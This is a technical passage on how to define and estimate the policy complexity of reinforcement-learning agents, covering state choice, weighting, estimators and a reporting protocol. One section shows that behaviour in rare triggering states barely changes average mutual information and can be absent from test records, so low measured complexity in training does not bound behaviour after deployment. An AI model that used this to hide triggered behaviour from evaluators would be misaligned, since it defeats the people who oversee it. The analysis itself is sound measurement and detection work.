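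The new theory also accounts for the policy's effect on which states come up, a problem that Leibfried and Grau-Moya set aside. Enami and Kashima prove that the alternating method approaches policies that it would leave unchanged, although these need not be the best ones. When the penalty on information is high enough, the method does find the fixed sequence. In simulations, the objective nearly settled within about a dozen rounds, but the policy took much longer. At one penalty level, the objective was almost the same after 20 rounds as after 100,000, but the system fluctuated more under the earlier policy. A program that stops when the objective stops improving can therefore leave the agent more random than it should be.

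### Using information early to need less later

Before these algorithms, van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, showed how an agent can choose its route to reduce the attention it will need. The original method for finding relevant information, the least an agent needs for a given level of reward, considered only the current step. Van Dijk and Polani add the expected cost of later steps:

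information cost of a state = information used now + expected information cost of the next state

The test uses a world of 40 by 17 cells, which an agent crosses from west to east by jumping east, north-east or south-east. The agent loses 1 point for each jump, or 10 if it lands in water. Two paths run over land, but the southern one ends in a strip of water. Two paths of lily pads run between them. Half the time, a jump from a lily pad lands one cell too far north or south.

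The northern land path and the two lily-pad paths are tied as the best routes across. Each lily-pad cell has only one best jump, so the agent has to know exactly where it is. On land, it needs less information about its position because several jumps are equally good.

An agent that considers only the current step is as likely to take the northern land path as the lily pads beside it. An agent that looks ahead takes the land path whenever it can. It uses an average of 0.78 bits of information per step, about 25% less than the other agent, and earns the same reward. It uses more information in the first five steps, while it gets onto the right path, and less after that. The two agents behave the same way on the lily pads, and most of the reduction comes from visiting them less often.

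The advantage falls to about 10% when the agent needs somewhat less than its best reward, and disappears as the required reward falls further. At the tightest limits on information, looking ahead does slightly worse. Van Dijk and Polani's method estimates future costs from the agent's previous policy, and they acknowledge that it may miss the best trade-off.

In the lily-pad world, the agent saves information without giving up any reward. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, consider agents that may also take a longer route because it is simpler. They measure the distance between two places as the penalty for the steps plus a weighted penalty for the information the agent uses on the way. As the weight on information increases, a short route with many careful turns can become longer, by this measure, than a detour that the agent can follow using little information.

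## How does the answer depend on which states are counted, and how often?

Policy complexity, I(S;A), depends on the policy, on how the analyst describes the states, and on how often each state occurs. Two analysts can therefore watch the same agent, make no mistakes, and report values that differ by a factor of ten.

### Adding and removing detail

Suppose the state consists of F, the features that the policy depends on, and U, everything else. Then π(a|f,u) = π(a|f). Dropping U doesn't change P(a), because the agent takes the same actions however the analyst describes the state. The policy cost of each decision is therefore the same with or without U, and so is its average, the policy complexity. For example, adding the colour of the walls to the state doesn't change the result if the agent ignores the walls.

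Merging states lowers the result if the policy distinguishes between them. Let G be the group that a state belongs to. An analyst who records only the group sees the average policy within it, π(a|g), and

I(S;A) = I(G;A) + average of D(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|g))

The last term is zero if the policy is the same in every state of a group, and positive otherwise. The missing bits are counted as conditional action entropy instead, so behaviour that depends on the state looks random. For example, a robot in a corridor might move right when its battery is charged and left when it is low, with the battery low 10% of the time at every position. The policy has a complexity of 0.47 bits if the state includes battery charge, but zero if the state is position alone, in which case the robot seems to turn back at random.

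Peng, Genewein and colleagues (2018), in *An information-theoretic on-line update principle for perception-action coupling*, reuse an example in which only some distinctions matter for acting. An animal should flee from all large animals, can hunt all medium-sized ones in the same way, and needs a different method for each kind of small one. Suppose there are four kinds of each size, all equally common, and the animal follows these rules. If the state is the kind of animal it meets, its policy complexity is 2.25 bits. Merging the four large kinds into one state and the four medium-sized kinds into another doesn't change this figure. Merging the small kinds as well reduces it to 1.58 bits.

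### The world and the agent's view of it

An agent often can't see the true state of the world. Peng and colleagues treat perception and action as two channels in a row, from the world Ω to an observation X and from the observation to an action A. They penalize I(Ω;X) and I(X;A) separately.

In a chain like this, I(Ω;A) can't be larger than I(Ω;X) or I(X;A). Suppose the world has two equally likely states, the agent's sensor is wrong 10% of the time, and the agent always acts on what the sensor shows. Then I(X;A) is 1 bit, but I(Ω;A) is only 0.53 bits. If the agent also presses the wrong button 10% of the time, I(X;A) falls to 0.53 bits and I(Ω;A) to 0.32 bits.

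I(X;A) better measures the decision rule, while I(Ω;A) better measures how far behaviour tracks the world. A low I(Ω;A) may mean only that the agent has a poor sensor. The limit also assumes that the agent knows about the world only through its current observation, which isn't true of an agent that remembers earlier ones.

### Randomness and the seed

Whether behaviour counts as random also depends on how it is described. Most programs make "random" choices with a pseudo-random generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no obvious pattern. *Retriever* (2026), which presents software for running robots, points out that a policy that samples its actions is a fixed function of its input and some random numbers. The software records those numbers, or the seed, as one more input so engineers can replay a run exactly.

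Suppose a program plays a game by choosing uniformly among four moves with a pseudorandom number generator, ignoring the position. If the state is the position in the game, policy complexity is zero. If the state also includes the generator's current internal state, the move is completely predictable, so H(A|S) is zero and the same program's policy complexity equals H(A), which is 2 bits. With the generator included in the state, policy complexity equals action entropy for every policy that gets its randomness this way.

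An analyst may be unable in practice to identify everything that predicts the actions and include it in the state. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to find a pattern. Cryptographers conjecture that there are generators whose output no observer with a realistic amount of computing time could tell from true randomness without the seed. If a policy uses such a generator to choose its actions, an analyst would need the seed to find any pattern in them, and could then calculate every move.

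Leaving the generator out makes sense if the question is how the agent responds to its surroundings. But an agent could scramble a real feature of its surroundings, such as the date, in the same way. Its actions would look random but depend entirely on the date, and an analyst who left out the date would miss this.

### How often each state comes up

An agent that turns in one state and goes straight in all the others has a deterministic policy, so its policy complexity equals its action entropy, which depends only on the fraction of time it spends in the turning state. Policy complexity is 0.08 bits if that fraction is 1% and 1 bit if it is half. The agent follows the same rule in both cases, unlike the people in Lai and Gershman's experiment on image frequency, whose choices changed too.

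Rare behaviour therefore has almost no effect on the average. Suppose an agent behaves differently in certain triggering states, which make up a share ε of its decisions, and let T record whether the current state is one of them. Then

I(S;A) = I(T;A) + (1 − ε) × I(S;A) in ordinary states + ε × I(S;A) in triggering states

The first term is at most the entropy of an event with probability ε, which is about 0.00002 bits for a trigger that occurs once in a million decisions. With four actions, the last term is at most 0.000002 bits. An elaborate alternative behaviour therefore adds hardly more to the mutual information than a single unusual action does.

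The individual policy costs are more revealing. If the agent takes some action only when triggered, that action has a policy cost of about 20 bits. But an analyst can see this only if the trigger occurs in the record, and a record of 100,000 decisions has a 90% chance of not containing it. The contribution also depends on how long the behaviour lasts. If each trigger leads to 1,000 steps of different behaviour, the share ε is about a thousandth, and the contribution can be about 0.01 bits or slightly more.

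### From training data to behaviour elsewhere

Policy complexity measured in training applies to the states that came up in training, weighted by how often they occurred. If an agent always goes left in one environment and always goes right in another, its policy complexity is zero in each. If the two environments are equally common and the state shows which one the agent is in, the complexity across both is 1 bit. Someone who tested only the first environment would correctly report zero bits, but wouldn't learn that the agent goes right in the second.

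If the state doesn't show which environment the agent is in, the combined figure is again zero, because the two behaviours average out to a 50/50 choice. Wu and Sims, for example, moved the hazards in their grid worlds, but the state was still only the agent's square. Pooling the records from all 20 maps would merge situations that call for different moves, unless the analyst added the map to the state.

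The equation for triggers bounds how far complexity after deployment can differ from the figure measured in training. Suppose an agent with four actions has a complexity of 0.1 bits in familiar states, and 10% of its decisions after deployment are in new ones. If the familiar states keep their relative frequencies, the overall complexity is at least 0.09 bits. It could be as high as 0.76 bits, because the new states can add at most 0.47 bits through I(T;A) and 0.2 bits through the last term. A developer who finds low complexity in training therefore can't conclude that the system will respond to few features of its surroundings after deployment.

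If only the state frequencies change, the analyst can calculate the new complexity from the same table of probabilities π(a|s), but has to recalculate P(a). Suppose the turning state makes up 1% of training and half of deployment. Averaging over deployment while keeping the training value of P(a) gives 3.3 bits, which is impossible for a policy with only two actions. The correct figure is 1 bit, and the other 2.3 bits measure how far the agent's overall action frequencies have moved from those in training.

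### Choosing a distribution

Wu and Sims use the policy's own visitation distribution. After training an agent for 1,000 episodes, they run it for another 100 and average the policy cost over the states it visits, so the result describes what the agent does. Leibfried and Grau-Moya note that many other algorithms take their states from a replay memory, a store of past experience. This store can contain states that only earlier versions of the policy visited.

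Archer and colleagues discuss several alternatives, including earlier measures that give every state equal weight. Equal weighting doesn't reflect that an agent rarely visits some states and often passes through others, such as those near a goal. In a large task, a uniform average would consist mostly of states the agent never visits, where training may have left its behaviour to chance.

Goal states cause a different problem because, in many models, an agent that reaches the goal stays there forever. A long-run average then consists almost entirely of time at the goal. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to reach the goal and then waits there for 990. On the way, the state determines which of two moves it makes, and it makes each equally often. Its policy complexity is 1 bit over the first ten steps but 0.09 bits over all 1,000. Archer and colleagues therefore count only the states in which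 the agent still has decisions to make. They also avoid discounting, which would give the first ten steps 65% of the total weight at a discount factor of 0.9.

Which states are counted, and how often, also affects how much information individual moves require. In one five-by-five grid, the goal is below and to the right of the centre, so an agent that starts from a random square usually moves down or right. The final move down from the square above the goal requires 1.35 bits, while the equally simple move up from the square below it requires 3.22 bits because the agent rarely needs to move up.

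At the other extreme, an analyst can choose the state distribution that maximizes I(S;A). This maximum is the policy's channel capacity. The table shows I(S;A) under the different choices for the agent that turns in one of 64 states.

| Distribution of states | Share of the turning state | Policy complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Visits during training | 1% | 0.08 |
| Visits during deployment | 10% | 0.47 |
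| Uniform | 1.6% | 0.12 |
| Worst case (channel capacity) | 50% | 1.00 |

Capacity fully counts rare behaviour. For a deterministic policy, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different actions the policy ever takes. But it gives most policies the same value, since any deterministic policy that uses all four moves somewhere has a capacity of 2 bits. It also requires the analyst to know what the agent would do in every state, including untested ones.

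Policy complexity is an average over states, but it does put some limit on the divergence in each one. It is a sum of nonnegative terms P(s) × D(π(·|s) ‖ P), so the divergence in any one state is at most I(S;A) / P(s). If policy complexity is 0.08 bits, a state that occurs 1% of the time can have a divergence of at most 8 bits. For a state that occurs once in a million decisions, the limit is 80,000 bits, which is too high to be useful.

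### Continuous states and actions

If both the state and the action are continuous, a deterministic policy can have infinite complexity. Suppose the state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the action equals the state. Dividing the range of actions into 10 equal bins gives a complexity of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. With 1,000 bins it is about 10 bits, and each doubling of the number of bins adds another bit. The general definition of mutual information takes the supremum over all such divisions, which is infinite here.

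*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that mutual information is infinite whenever two continuous variables are linked by a fixed function over some range. Even a weak response, such as an action equal to a thousandth of the state, carries infinite information, because someone who measured the action exactly could work out the state. But a policy that switches between two fixed values has a complexity of at most 1 bit, even if the state is continuous.

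Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a program always produces a finite figure, even when the true value is infinite. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) warns that in that case the estimate reflects the estimator and the data more than the quantity itself.

Noise in the actions makes the value finite. If the state and the noise both follow bell curves and the action is their sum, then

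I(S;A) = ½ log₂(1 + variance of state / variance of noise)

The complexity is 3.3 bits when the noise has a tenth of the state's standard deviation, and 10 bits when it has a thousandth. The noise has to affect every part of the action that varies with the state, since a robot with one perfectly precise joint would still have infinite complexity. The agents that Malloy and colleagues trained choose actions from bell curves, so their complexity is finite. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding noise to observations or actions to solve the same problem when measuring empowerment. An analyst who adds noise has to report the amount, because the result depends on it.

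Saanum and colleagues compared robots by how much reward they earned per bit of policy complexity. They made the policies deterministic, sorted the actions into bins, and used the action entropy as the complexity. The reward per bit therefore depends on the width of the bins. If two agents earn the same reward and have complexities of 2 and 4 bits, the first earns twice as much per bit. If their actions vary smoothly, making the bins ten times narrower adds about 3.3 bits to each complexity, and the first agent then earns only about 1.4 times as much per bit.

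Narrower bins would favour agents that use only a few distinct actions. One of Saanum and colleagues' agents learned to hold some joints at a constant value and switch others between two extremes. Such behaviour has roughly the same entropy at any fine resolution.

### The length of a time step

Policy complexity is measured in bits per decision, so it depends on what counts as one decision. Saanum and colleagues' episodes lasted 1,000 simulator steps, but their agents held each action for two, four or eight steps. On one walking task, one of their own agents held each action for four steps and the others for two, so it made 250 decisions per episode while the others made 500. If all the agents had used the same number of bits per decision, that agent would have used half as many bits per episode as the others.

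Multiplying policy complexity by the number of decisions per second doesn't give a reliable information rate. Suppose a signal is set at random to left or right once a second, and the agent always steers in the direction it shows. Policy complexity is 1 bit per decision whether the agent steers once or 100 times a second. At 100 decisions a second, multiplying gives 100 bits a second, although the signal supplies only one new bit. The other 99 decisions repeat that bit, but policy complexity doesn't account for the repetition because it treats each decision separately.

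### A principled way to choose a coarse state

In a complicated environment, the analyst has to leave out some detail, and rate-distortion theory can help to decide what. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, groups situations according to their consequences. Two state-action pairs are close together if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar states. The method then looks for abstract states S̄ and abstract actions Ā that minimise

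I(S̄;S) + λ I(Ā;S,A|S̄) + β × average distortion

The first two terms measure how much detail about states and actions the abstraction keeps, and λ sets the weight on detail about actions relative to detail about states. The distortion is the distance between an original state-action pair and the pair that represents it in the abstraction. A higher β gives a finer abstraction. The learning program starts with a coarse abstraction and moves to a finer one once its remaining learning error is as small as the error due to the abstraction.

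Rosas tested the method on three small tasks: finding a way through a building (Four Rooms), picking up and delivering a passenger (Taxi), and fetching a key to open a door (DoorKey). The table shows how much detail remained when the agent first reached optimal performance, measured as the effective numbers of states and actions (two to the power of the bits kept) divided by the original numbers.

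| Task | States kept | Actions kept | State-action pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 37% | 86% | 32% |
| Taxi | 67% | 24% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 37% | 36% | 13% |

Merging only states that were exactly equivalent would have removed no states in any of the tasks. Merging exactly equivalent state-action pairs, which lets different actions play the same role in different states, would have kept 95% of the pairs in Four Rooms, 33% in Taxi and 20% in DoorKey. Tolerating small differences therefore accounts for most of the saving in Four Rooms, but only a small part in the other two tasks. In a fourth task, keeping a ring of up to seven computers running, the abstract states mainly reflected recognisable features, such as how many machines had failed and whether the failed machines were next to each other.

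In this method, I(S̄;S) measures how finely the abstraction S̄ describes the state S, so it isn't policy complexity. But an analyst could choose the coarsest S̄ that still allows, say, 99% of the best possible return, then use S̄ as the state and calculate I(S̄;A). This replaces a judgement about which details matter with a rule that other people can apply.

The rule has two drawbacks. Rosas gives every state-action pair equal weight, and a small average distortion doesn't rule out a large one in a particular state. With a uniform distribution over 400 states, the worst error could be 400 times the average. More seriously, the method discards details that don't affect rewards or what happens next, but an agent may respond to them. If a mark on the wall triggers unusual behaviour, the abstraction will leave out the mark and the behaviour will look like noise. An analyst looking for unexpected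 dependence should therefore also calculate I(S;A) with a detailed state. A large gap between the two figures means the agent's actions depend on details the abstraction leaves out.

### What to report

Researchers who report policy complexity should say how they define the state, including whether it is the true state or the agent's observation, and whether it includes any source of randomness. They should also give the set of actions, or the bin width or noise level if actions are continuous, and say how much time one decision covers. They should explain where the states come from, how they are weighted, and how goal states are treated, and confirm that P(a) comes from the same state distribution.

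Researchers can report all this in a few lines, as in this example: "Policy complexity was 0.47 bits per decision. The state was the agent's true square, without the random-number generator, and the actions were the four moves, one per time step. We weighted states by the agent's visits in 100 test episodes on the training map, left out the goal, and calculated P(a) from the same visits." If they also publish the action probabilities and visit counts for each state, others can recalculate the figure for any other weighting of those states.

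## How can the quantity be estimated for a deep network agent?

A network that chooses from a fixed set of actions normally computes a probability for each one, so running it once on a state gives the whole distribution π(·|s). Researchers who study people have to infer that distribution from the keys people press. Even with a network, researchers need a sample to estimate how often each state comes up.

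### Averaging the action probabilities

For discrete actions, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the agent and collect K states, s₁ to s_K.
2. Average the action probabilities over these states to estimate the marginal action distribution, P̂(a) = (1/K) Σₖ π(a|sₖ).
3. Compute the divergence D(π(·|sₖ) ‖ P̂) for each state, and average the results.

The estimate is slightly too low on average because the estimated marginal P̂ is computed from the same states as the policies it is compared with, so it lies closer to them than the true marginal P does. The average shortfall is the expected divergence of P̂ from P. For a large number K of independently sampled states, this is at most about (|A| − 1) / (2K ln 2) bits, where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions and 5,000 states, that is 0.0004 bits.

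The estimate from K states also can't exceed log₂ K bits, or 6 bits with 64 states, because each state's probabilities are part of the average. Batch size limits Wang and colleagues' score in the same way for reasoning. This limit doesn't matter for an agent with four actions, whose complexity can't exceed 2 bits, but it matters for a robot with finely graded movements or a language model that can write many different replies.

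*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) pairs this kind of lower bound with an upper bound. The upper bound differs only in leaving each state out of the average it is compared with, so P̂ for state k comes from the other K − 1 states. The earlier agent, which has two equally likely states and chooses correctly 90% of the time, has a policy complexity of 0.53 bits. With 20 sampled states, the lower bound averages 0.51 bits and the upper bound 0.56 bits. With 2,000 states, they differ by less than a thousandth of a bit.

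Both bounds hold only on average over samples, so the true value can fall outside them in any one sample. The upper bound can also vary widely from sample to sample. If the agent takes an action 99% of the time in one sampled state and one time in a million in all the others, that state alone contributes about 20 bits to the sum. Poole and colleagues found that the upper bound had a large bias and variance when the sample was too small.

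### Counting sampled actions

Researchers who have only a record of states and actions can count how often each pair occurs and put the frequencies into the formula for mutual information, but the result is usually too high. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (Ince, Schultz and Panzeri, 2015) explains that in a small sample of nerve cell recordings, responses to two stimuli differ by chance, and the formula counts this difference as information. Similarly, an agent that tosses a coin in every state will get more heads in some states than in others, so its actions will seem to depend on the state.

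For |S| states, |A| actions and N samples, Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, give the approximate bias as

(|S| − 1)(|A| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 5,000 samples, the approximate bias is 0.43 bits. The approximation assumes that every possible action occurs many times in each state, and five samples per state are too few for that. If an agent chooses uniformly at random and visits each state exactly five times, the estimate from counts averages 0.54 bits, although the true value is zero.

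The bias also depends on the policy. Panzeri and Treves's more general formula includes only the actions that can occur in each state. For a deterministic policy with the same numbers of states, actions and samples, the bias is −0.0004 bits, because the agent takes the same action on every visit to a state. Estimating complexity from counts therefore makes random agents look more complex than they are but barely affects the estimate for deterministic ones. If an agent starts by acting at random and learns a distinct response to each state, its measured complexity will rise by less than its true complexity.

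The problem is worst when no state repeats, as with camera images. Each state then has a single recorded action, so the conditional action entropy appears to be zero and the estimate equals the action entropy. *Limitations to estimating mutual information in large neural populations* (2020) describes the same failure in brain recordings. If all the observed patterns are distinct, the estimate is the same regardless of the true relation.

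Several methods correct the bias caused by a limited sample. One subtracts an approximate value of the bias. Another calculates the mutual information from all the data, from halves and from quarters, then extrapolates to an unlimited sample. A third shuffles the actions among the states, so that any remaining dependence is due to chance, and subtracts the information measured in the shuffled data. Panzeri and Treves warn that shuffling can greatly overestimate the bias when many actions never occur in some states, as in a deterministic policy.

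The table compares the methods on two agents, each with four equally common actions and exactly five visits to each of 1,000 states. The figures are average estimates in bits.

| Method | Random agent (true value 0) | Deterministic agent (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.54 | 2.00 |
| Counting, minus the approximate bias of 0.43 | 0.10 | 1.57 |
| Counting, minus the information after shuffling | 0.00 | 1.46 |
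| Bayesian average, with 0.1 added to each count | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| Averaging the network's probabilities | 0.00 | 2.00 |

No count-based correction works for both agents. *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) proposes an estimator for data in which one variable is well sampled and the other is not. This estimator suits an agent with few actions and many states. Researchers who can read the network's probabilities don't need to correct the counts.

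### The estimator behind the human studies

The Bayesian average in the table is the method that the 2020 study of the image task and *Ebb and Flow* used for people, whose action probabilities nobody can read. Hutter, in *Distribution of Mutual Information*, derived it. The method treats the true probability of each state-action pair as unknown. It starts from a Dirichlet prior, which works like adding a small number of imaginary observations, α, to every cell of the table of counts. It then averages the mutual information over all the probability tables that could have produced the data, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. The average has an exact formula, in nats:

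E[I] = (1/n) Σ n(s,a) [ψ(n(s,a) + 1) − ψ(n(s) + 1) − ψ(n(a) + 1) + ψ(n + 1)]

Here n(s,a) is the count for a state-action pair, n(s) and n(a) are the totals for its state and its action, and n is the total over all pairs. All of these counts include the imaginary observations. The digamma function, ψ, has ψ(x + 1) close to ln x when x is large. Replacing ψ(x + 1) with ln x turns the formula into the ordinary estimate from counts.

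Hutter's average does not remove the upward bias of counting. Hutter shows that, for large samples, it exceeds the value calculated directly from the same table by about (|S| − 1)(|A| − 1) / (2n) nats, which has the same form and sign as the bias. Only the imaginary observations lower the estimate, by making the states look more alike, so the result depends on α. In the table above, α = 0.1 gives an estimate that is too high for the random agent and too low for the deterministic one.

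*Bayesian and Quasi-Bayesian Estimators for Mutual Information from Discrete Data* (Archer, Park and Pillow, 2013) tested the method on simulated data. With 100 samples from tables of 10 by 100 cells, setting α to 0.5 or 1 largely determined the estimate regardless of the data. Much smaller values did reasonably well if most of the probability was in a few cells. The 2020 study therefore chose α = 0.1, because each state had only one rewarded action.

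The human studies also had far fewer states than most network agents encounter. A block of the image task might show six images about 13 times each, with three possible keys. Counting then gives a bias of about 0.09 bits, which is small compared with the maximum of 1.58 bits but large compared with some differences between people.

### Upper bounds from a default policy or a noisy layer

An agent that is penalized for departing from a default policy that is the same in every state already computes an upper bound on its complexity. As with the fixed defaults above, the bound exceeds the complexity by D(P ‖ ρ), the divergence of the true marginal distribution of actions from the default. If an agent takes one of its four actions 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, a uniform default makes the bound 0.64 bits too high.

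A learned default gives a closer estimate but may lag behind the policy. In MIRACLE, by Leibfried and Grau-Moya, the default is learned partly from actions taken by earlier versions of the agent. Researchers can reduce the overestimate after training by freezing the policy and refitting the default to its current behaviour.

The default must also not depend on the current action. During training, Wu and Sims's MI-SARSA adds each new action to the running average before it calculates that action's policy cost, so the default already leans towards that action and the result might not be an upper bound. If there were four actions and the latest had a weight of 1% in the average, this would lower the measured policy cost by about 0.04 bits per decision.

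A second upper bound uses an internal layer of the network, Z. Suppose the state affects the action only through Z, and the network adds random noise to Z. The action can't carry more information about the state than Z does, so I(S;A) ≤ I(S;Z). This is a case of the data processing inequality, which *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) states in its general form. If the noise has a known distribution, researchers can bound I(S;Z) in the same way as for actions, by averaging over states the divergence of Z's distribution in each state from a fixed reference distribution.

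This bound may be very loose, because a layer can carry details that never affect the choice. A layer like the earlier bell-curve example, with noise a tenth as large as the signal, can carry 3.3 bits, but an agent with two actions can use at most one bit. The bound also fails if a connection bypasses the layer. If the layer has no noise, researchers can't add some to measure it, because that would change the policy.

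### Continuous actions and very large action sets

A network that controls a robot often outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve and draws its action from that curve. Researchers can still calculate the probability density of any action in any state. They can't easily compute the divergence exactly, because the marginal is a mixture of many bell curves, but they can sample one action aₖ in each state and average

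log₂ [π(aₖ|sₖ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ π(aₖ|sⱼ))]

Poole and colleagues give the lower bound in this form. Leaving out the term for j = k and dividing by K − 1 instead of K gives the upper bound. If the policy carries 10 bits per decision, the lower bound needs more than 1,024 states to reach the true value.

The method compares every action with every state. For a robot this takes little compute, because the network runs only once per state to give the mean and variance of the action. A language model has to score each reply separately under each prompt, as in the cross-scoring method of Wang and colleagues, so 1,000 prompts with one reply each require a million scores.

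The contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB) avoids estimating the marginal action distribution. It takes the average log probability of each action in its own state and subtracts the average log probability of the same action in other states. With the exact policy probabilities, the difference is never below I(S;A), but it can be far above it when the policy is nearly deterministic. For the two-state agent that is right 90% of the time, CLUB gives 1.27 bits instead of 0.53, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for two actions. At 99% accuracy, it gives 3.25 bits instead of 0.92.

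### Working from samples alone

Some policies don't provide usable action probabilities. The agent may choose its actions through a complicated random process, or its developer may release only a record of its behaviour. In these cases, researchers can train a second network to detect the dependence between states and actions.

The Barber–Agakov bound uses a network q(s|a) that guesses the state from the action:

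I(S;A) ≥ H(S) + average of log₂ q(s|a)

Suppose there are four equally likely states, and the agent takes one action in the first two and another in the last two. Given the action, the best guess assigns a probability of one half to each of the two possible states, so the bound is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which equals the true mutual information. If the network instead assigns 0.8 to one of them and 0.2 to the other, the bound drops to 0.68 bits. The method requires the entropy of the states, which researchers rarely know when the states are images.

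Contrastive methods avoid this requirement by comparing real state-action pairs with pairs in which the action comes from a different state. MINE (mutual information neural estimation) trains a network T(s,a) to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to mismatched ones. It uses the bound

I(S;A) ≥ average of T over real pairs − ln(average of exp(T) over mismatched pairs)

in nats. The bound holds for exact averages, but Poole and colleagues point out that estimates from a finite sample are neither upper nor lower bounds. A few rare mismatched pairs with high scores can dominate the second average, and the sample may contain none of them.

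InfoNCE instead trains the network to pick out the state that produced a given action from a batch of K candidates. Its estimates vary much less from batch to batch, but they can't exceed log₂ K bits. In tests by Poole and colleagues with batches of 64, the estimates levelled off near this limit of 6 bits. None of the methods tested had both low bias and low variance when the true mutual information was high.

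McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. If a method gives a valid lower bound at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution, then with N ≥ 50 samples it will almost always report no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats. This is because N samples have at least a one-in-four chance of missing an event with probability 1/N, and such an event can greatly change the true value. McAllester and Stratos also found a mistake in an earlier proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

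With 5,000 samples, the limit on a guaranteed lower bound is about 32 bits. This doesn't affect an agent with a handful of actions, but it matters for a language model whose long replies may carry hundreds of bits about the prompt. For such cases, McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee and estimating the two entropies separately. One model predicts the action without the state, and another predicts it from the state. The first model's average prediction error minus the second's, in bits, estimates I(S;A).

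This approach also works well for records of agents with few actions. The overall action frequencies give H(A) almost exactly, and an imperfect predictive model can only overstate H(A|S) on average in new data. Subtracting this estimate of H(A|S) from H(A) therefore gives something close to a true lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound tightens as the model's predictions improve.

### Recent benchmarks

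Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators on data with known mutual information and found that none was best in every case. When the variables had few dimensions, methods based on distances between neighbouring data points were more accurate than MINE and InfoNCE and needed less computation. MINE and InfoNCE worked well with small samples if the true value was low but failed when it was high. Methods based on diffusion models, the kind of network used in many image generators, worked better for high values, but they needed more data and tended to overestimate.

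More data didn't always help much. For pairs of one-dimensional variables, the average error of one version of InfoNCE fell from 3.07 with 100 samples to 1.20 with 1,000, but only to 1.07 with 10,000. Changing the network's size also made little difference.

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) presents a modified version of InfoNCE and tests it on Gaussian data, images of digits and film reviews, with true mutual information from 2 to 10 bits. With batches of only 64, its estimates followed the true values more closely than those of the other neural estimators tested. None of the tests used policies, and the paired images or reviews shared only a class label, such as which digit an image showed. An agent's actions can depend on its state in much less obvious ways, so researchers should test an estimator on policies before relying on it.

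### A protocol

For an agent with readable action probabilities, the following steps give a figure that others can check.

1. Fix the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choices are, and use the probabilities from which the agent actually draws. The two-state agent that is right 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 has a complexity of 0.53 bits. The same network has 0.19 bits at a temperature of 2 and 0.90 bits at 0.5. Any rule that blocks some actions or adds random exploration also changes the probabilities.

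2. Collect new episodes after training and divide them into two sets. Use the first set to fit the default policy and the second to measure the divergence from it. A default fitted to the same states would make the divergence too small, and the result would no longer be an upper bound.

3. Report both bounds. The average over the second set gives the lower one, and the default from the first set gives the upper one. If the leave-one-out method supplies the upper bound instead, leave out the whole episode to which a state belongs. Neighbouring states are often nearly identical, so leaving out one state while keeping its neighbours changes almost nothing.

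4. Calculate the margin of error by resampling whole episodes. Draw episodes at random from the second set, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Recalculate both bounds, repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Ten thousand states from 20 episodes may contain little more evidence than a few hundred independent states, and resampling single states would hide this.

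5. Run the same program on small tasks with known answers. It should give 0 bits for an agent that always takes the same action, 0 for one that chooses at random, 1 for the agent with two pairs of states, and 0.53 for the agent that is right 90% of the time. The random agent is the most useful check, because a program that counts sampled actions by mistake will give it a complexity well above zero.

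## How is policy information measured when an agent has memory?

An agent with memory can act on something it saw earlier and no longer sees. Policy complexity, I(S;A), doesn't capture this dependence if S covers only the current step. It can also be positive when the agent's actions correlate with the current state but don't depend on it. Comparing whole histories of states and actions removes, or at least reduces, both errors.

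### Directed information

Write Sᵗ for all the states from step 1 to step t, and Aᵗ⁻¹ for all the actions before step t. Over n steps, the directed information from states to actions is

I(Sⁿ → Aⁿ) = Σₜ I(Sᵗ; Aₜ | Aᵗ⁻¹)

Each term is the information that the states so far give about the current action, beyond what earlier actions already reveal. It is the average of

log [P(aₜ|sᵗ,aᵗ⁻¹) / P(aₜ|aᵗ⁻¹)]

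For an agent with memory, the measure resembles policy complexity, but the policy can depend on the whole history, and the default it is compared with is a prediction from the agent's earlier actions instead of its overall action frequencies.

James Massey defined directed information in 1990 to study communication channels with feedback. As Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, recount, Massey drew on earlier work by Hans Marko, who had used similar quantities to analyse how two monkeys influenced each other's behaviour. Massey also showed that the mutual information between two whole sequences splits into a part for each direction:

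I(Sⁿ;Aⁿ) = I(Sⁿ → Aⁿ) + Σₜ I(Aᵗ⁻¹; Sₜ | Sᵗ⁻¹)

The last sum measures how much the agent's past actions help to predict the next state, beyond what past states reveal.

Transfer entropy is similar to directed information but uses only a limited history. In its original form, it measures how much the last few states, excluding the current one, help to predict an action, given the last few actions. An agent that responds immediately to a fresh random cue then has zero transfer entropy, although its directed information is 1 bit per step. Some researchers who work on agents include the current state, so a reported transfer entropy is hard to interpret without its definition.

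### Three agents

Suppose a light shows left or right at random at every step, and an agent always chooses the direction the light showed one step earlier. The current light doesn't help predict the current action, so I(S;A) is zero. But the history of the light determines the action, and earlier actions don't help predict it, so the directed information is 1 bit per step.

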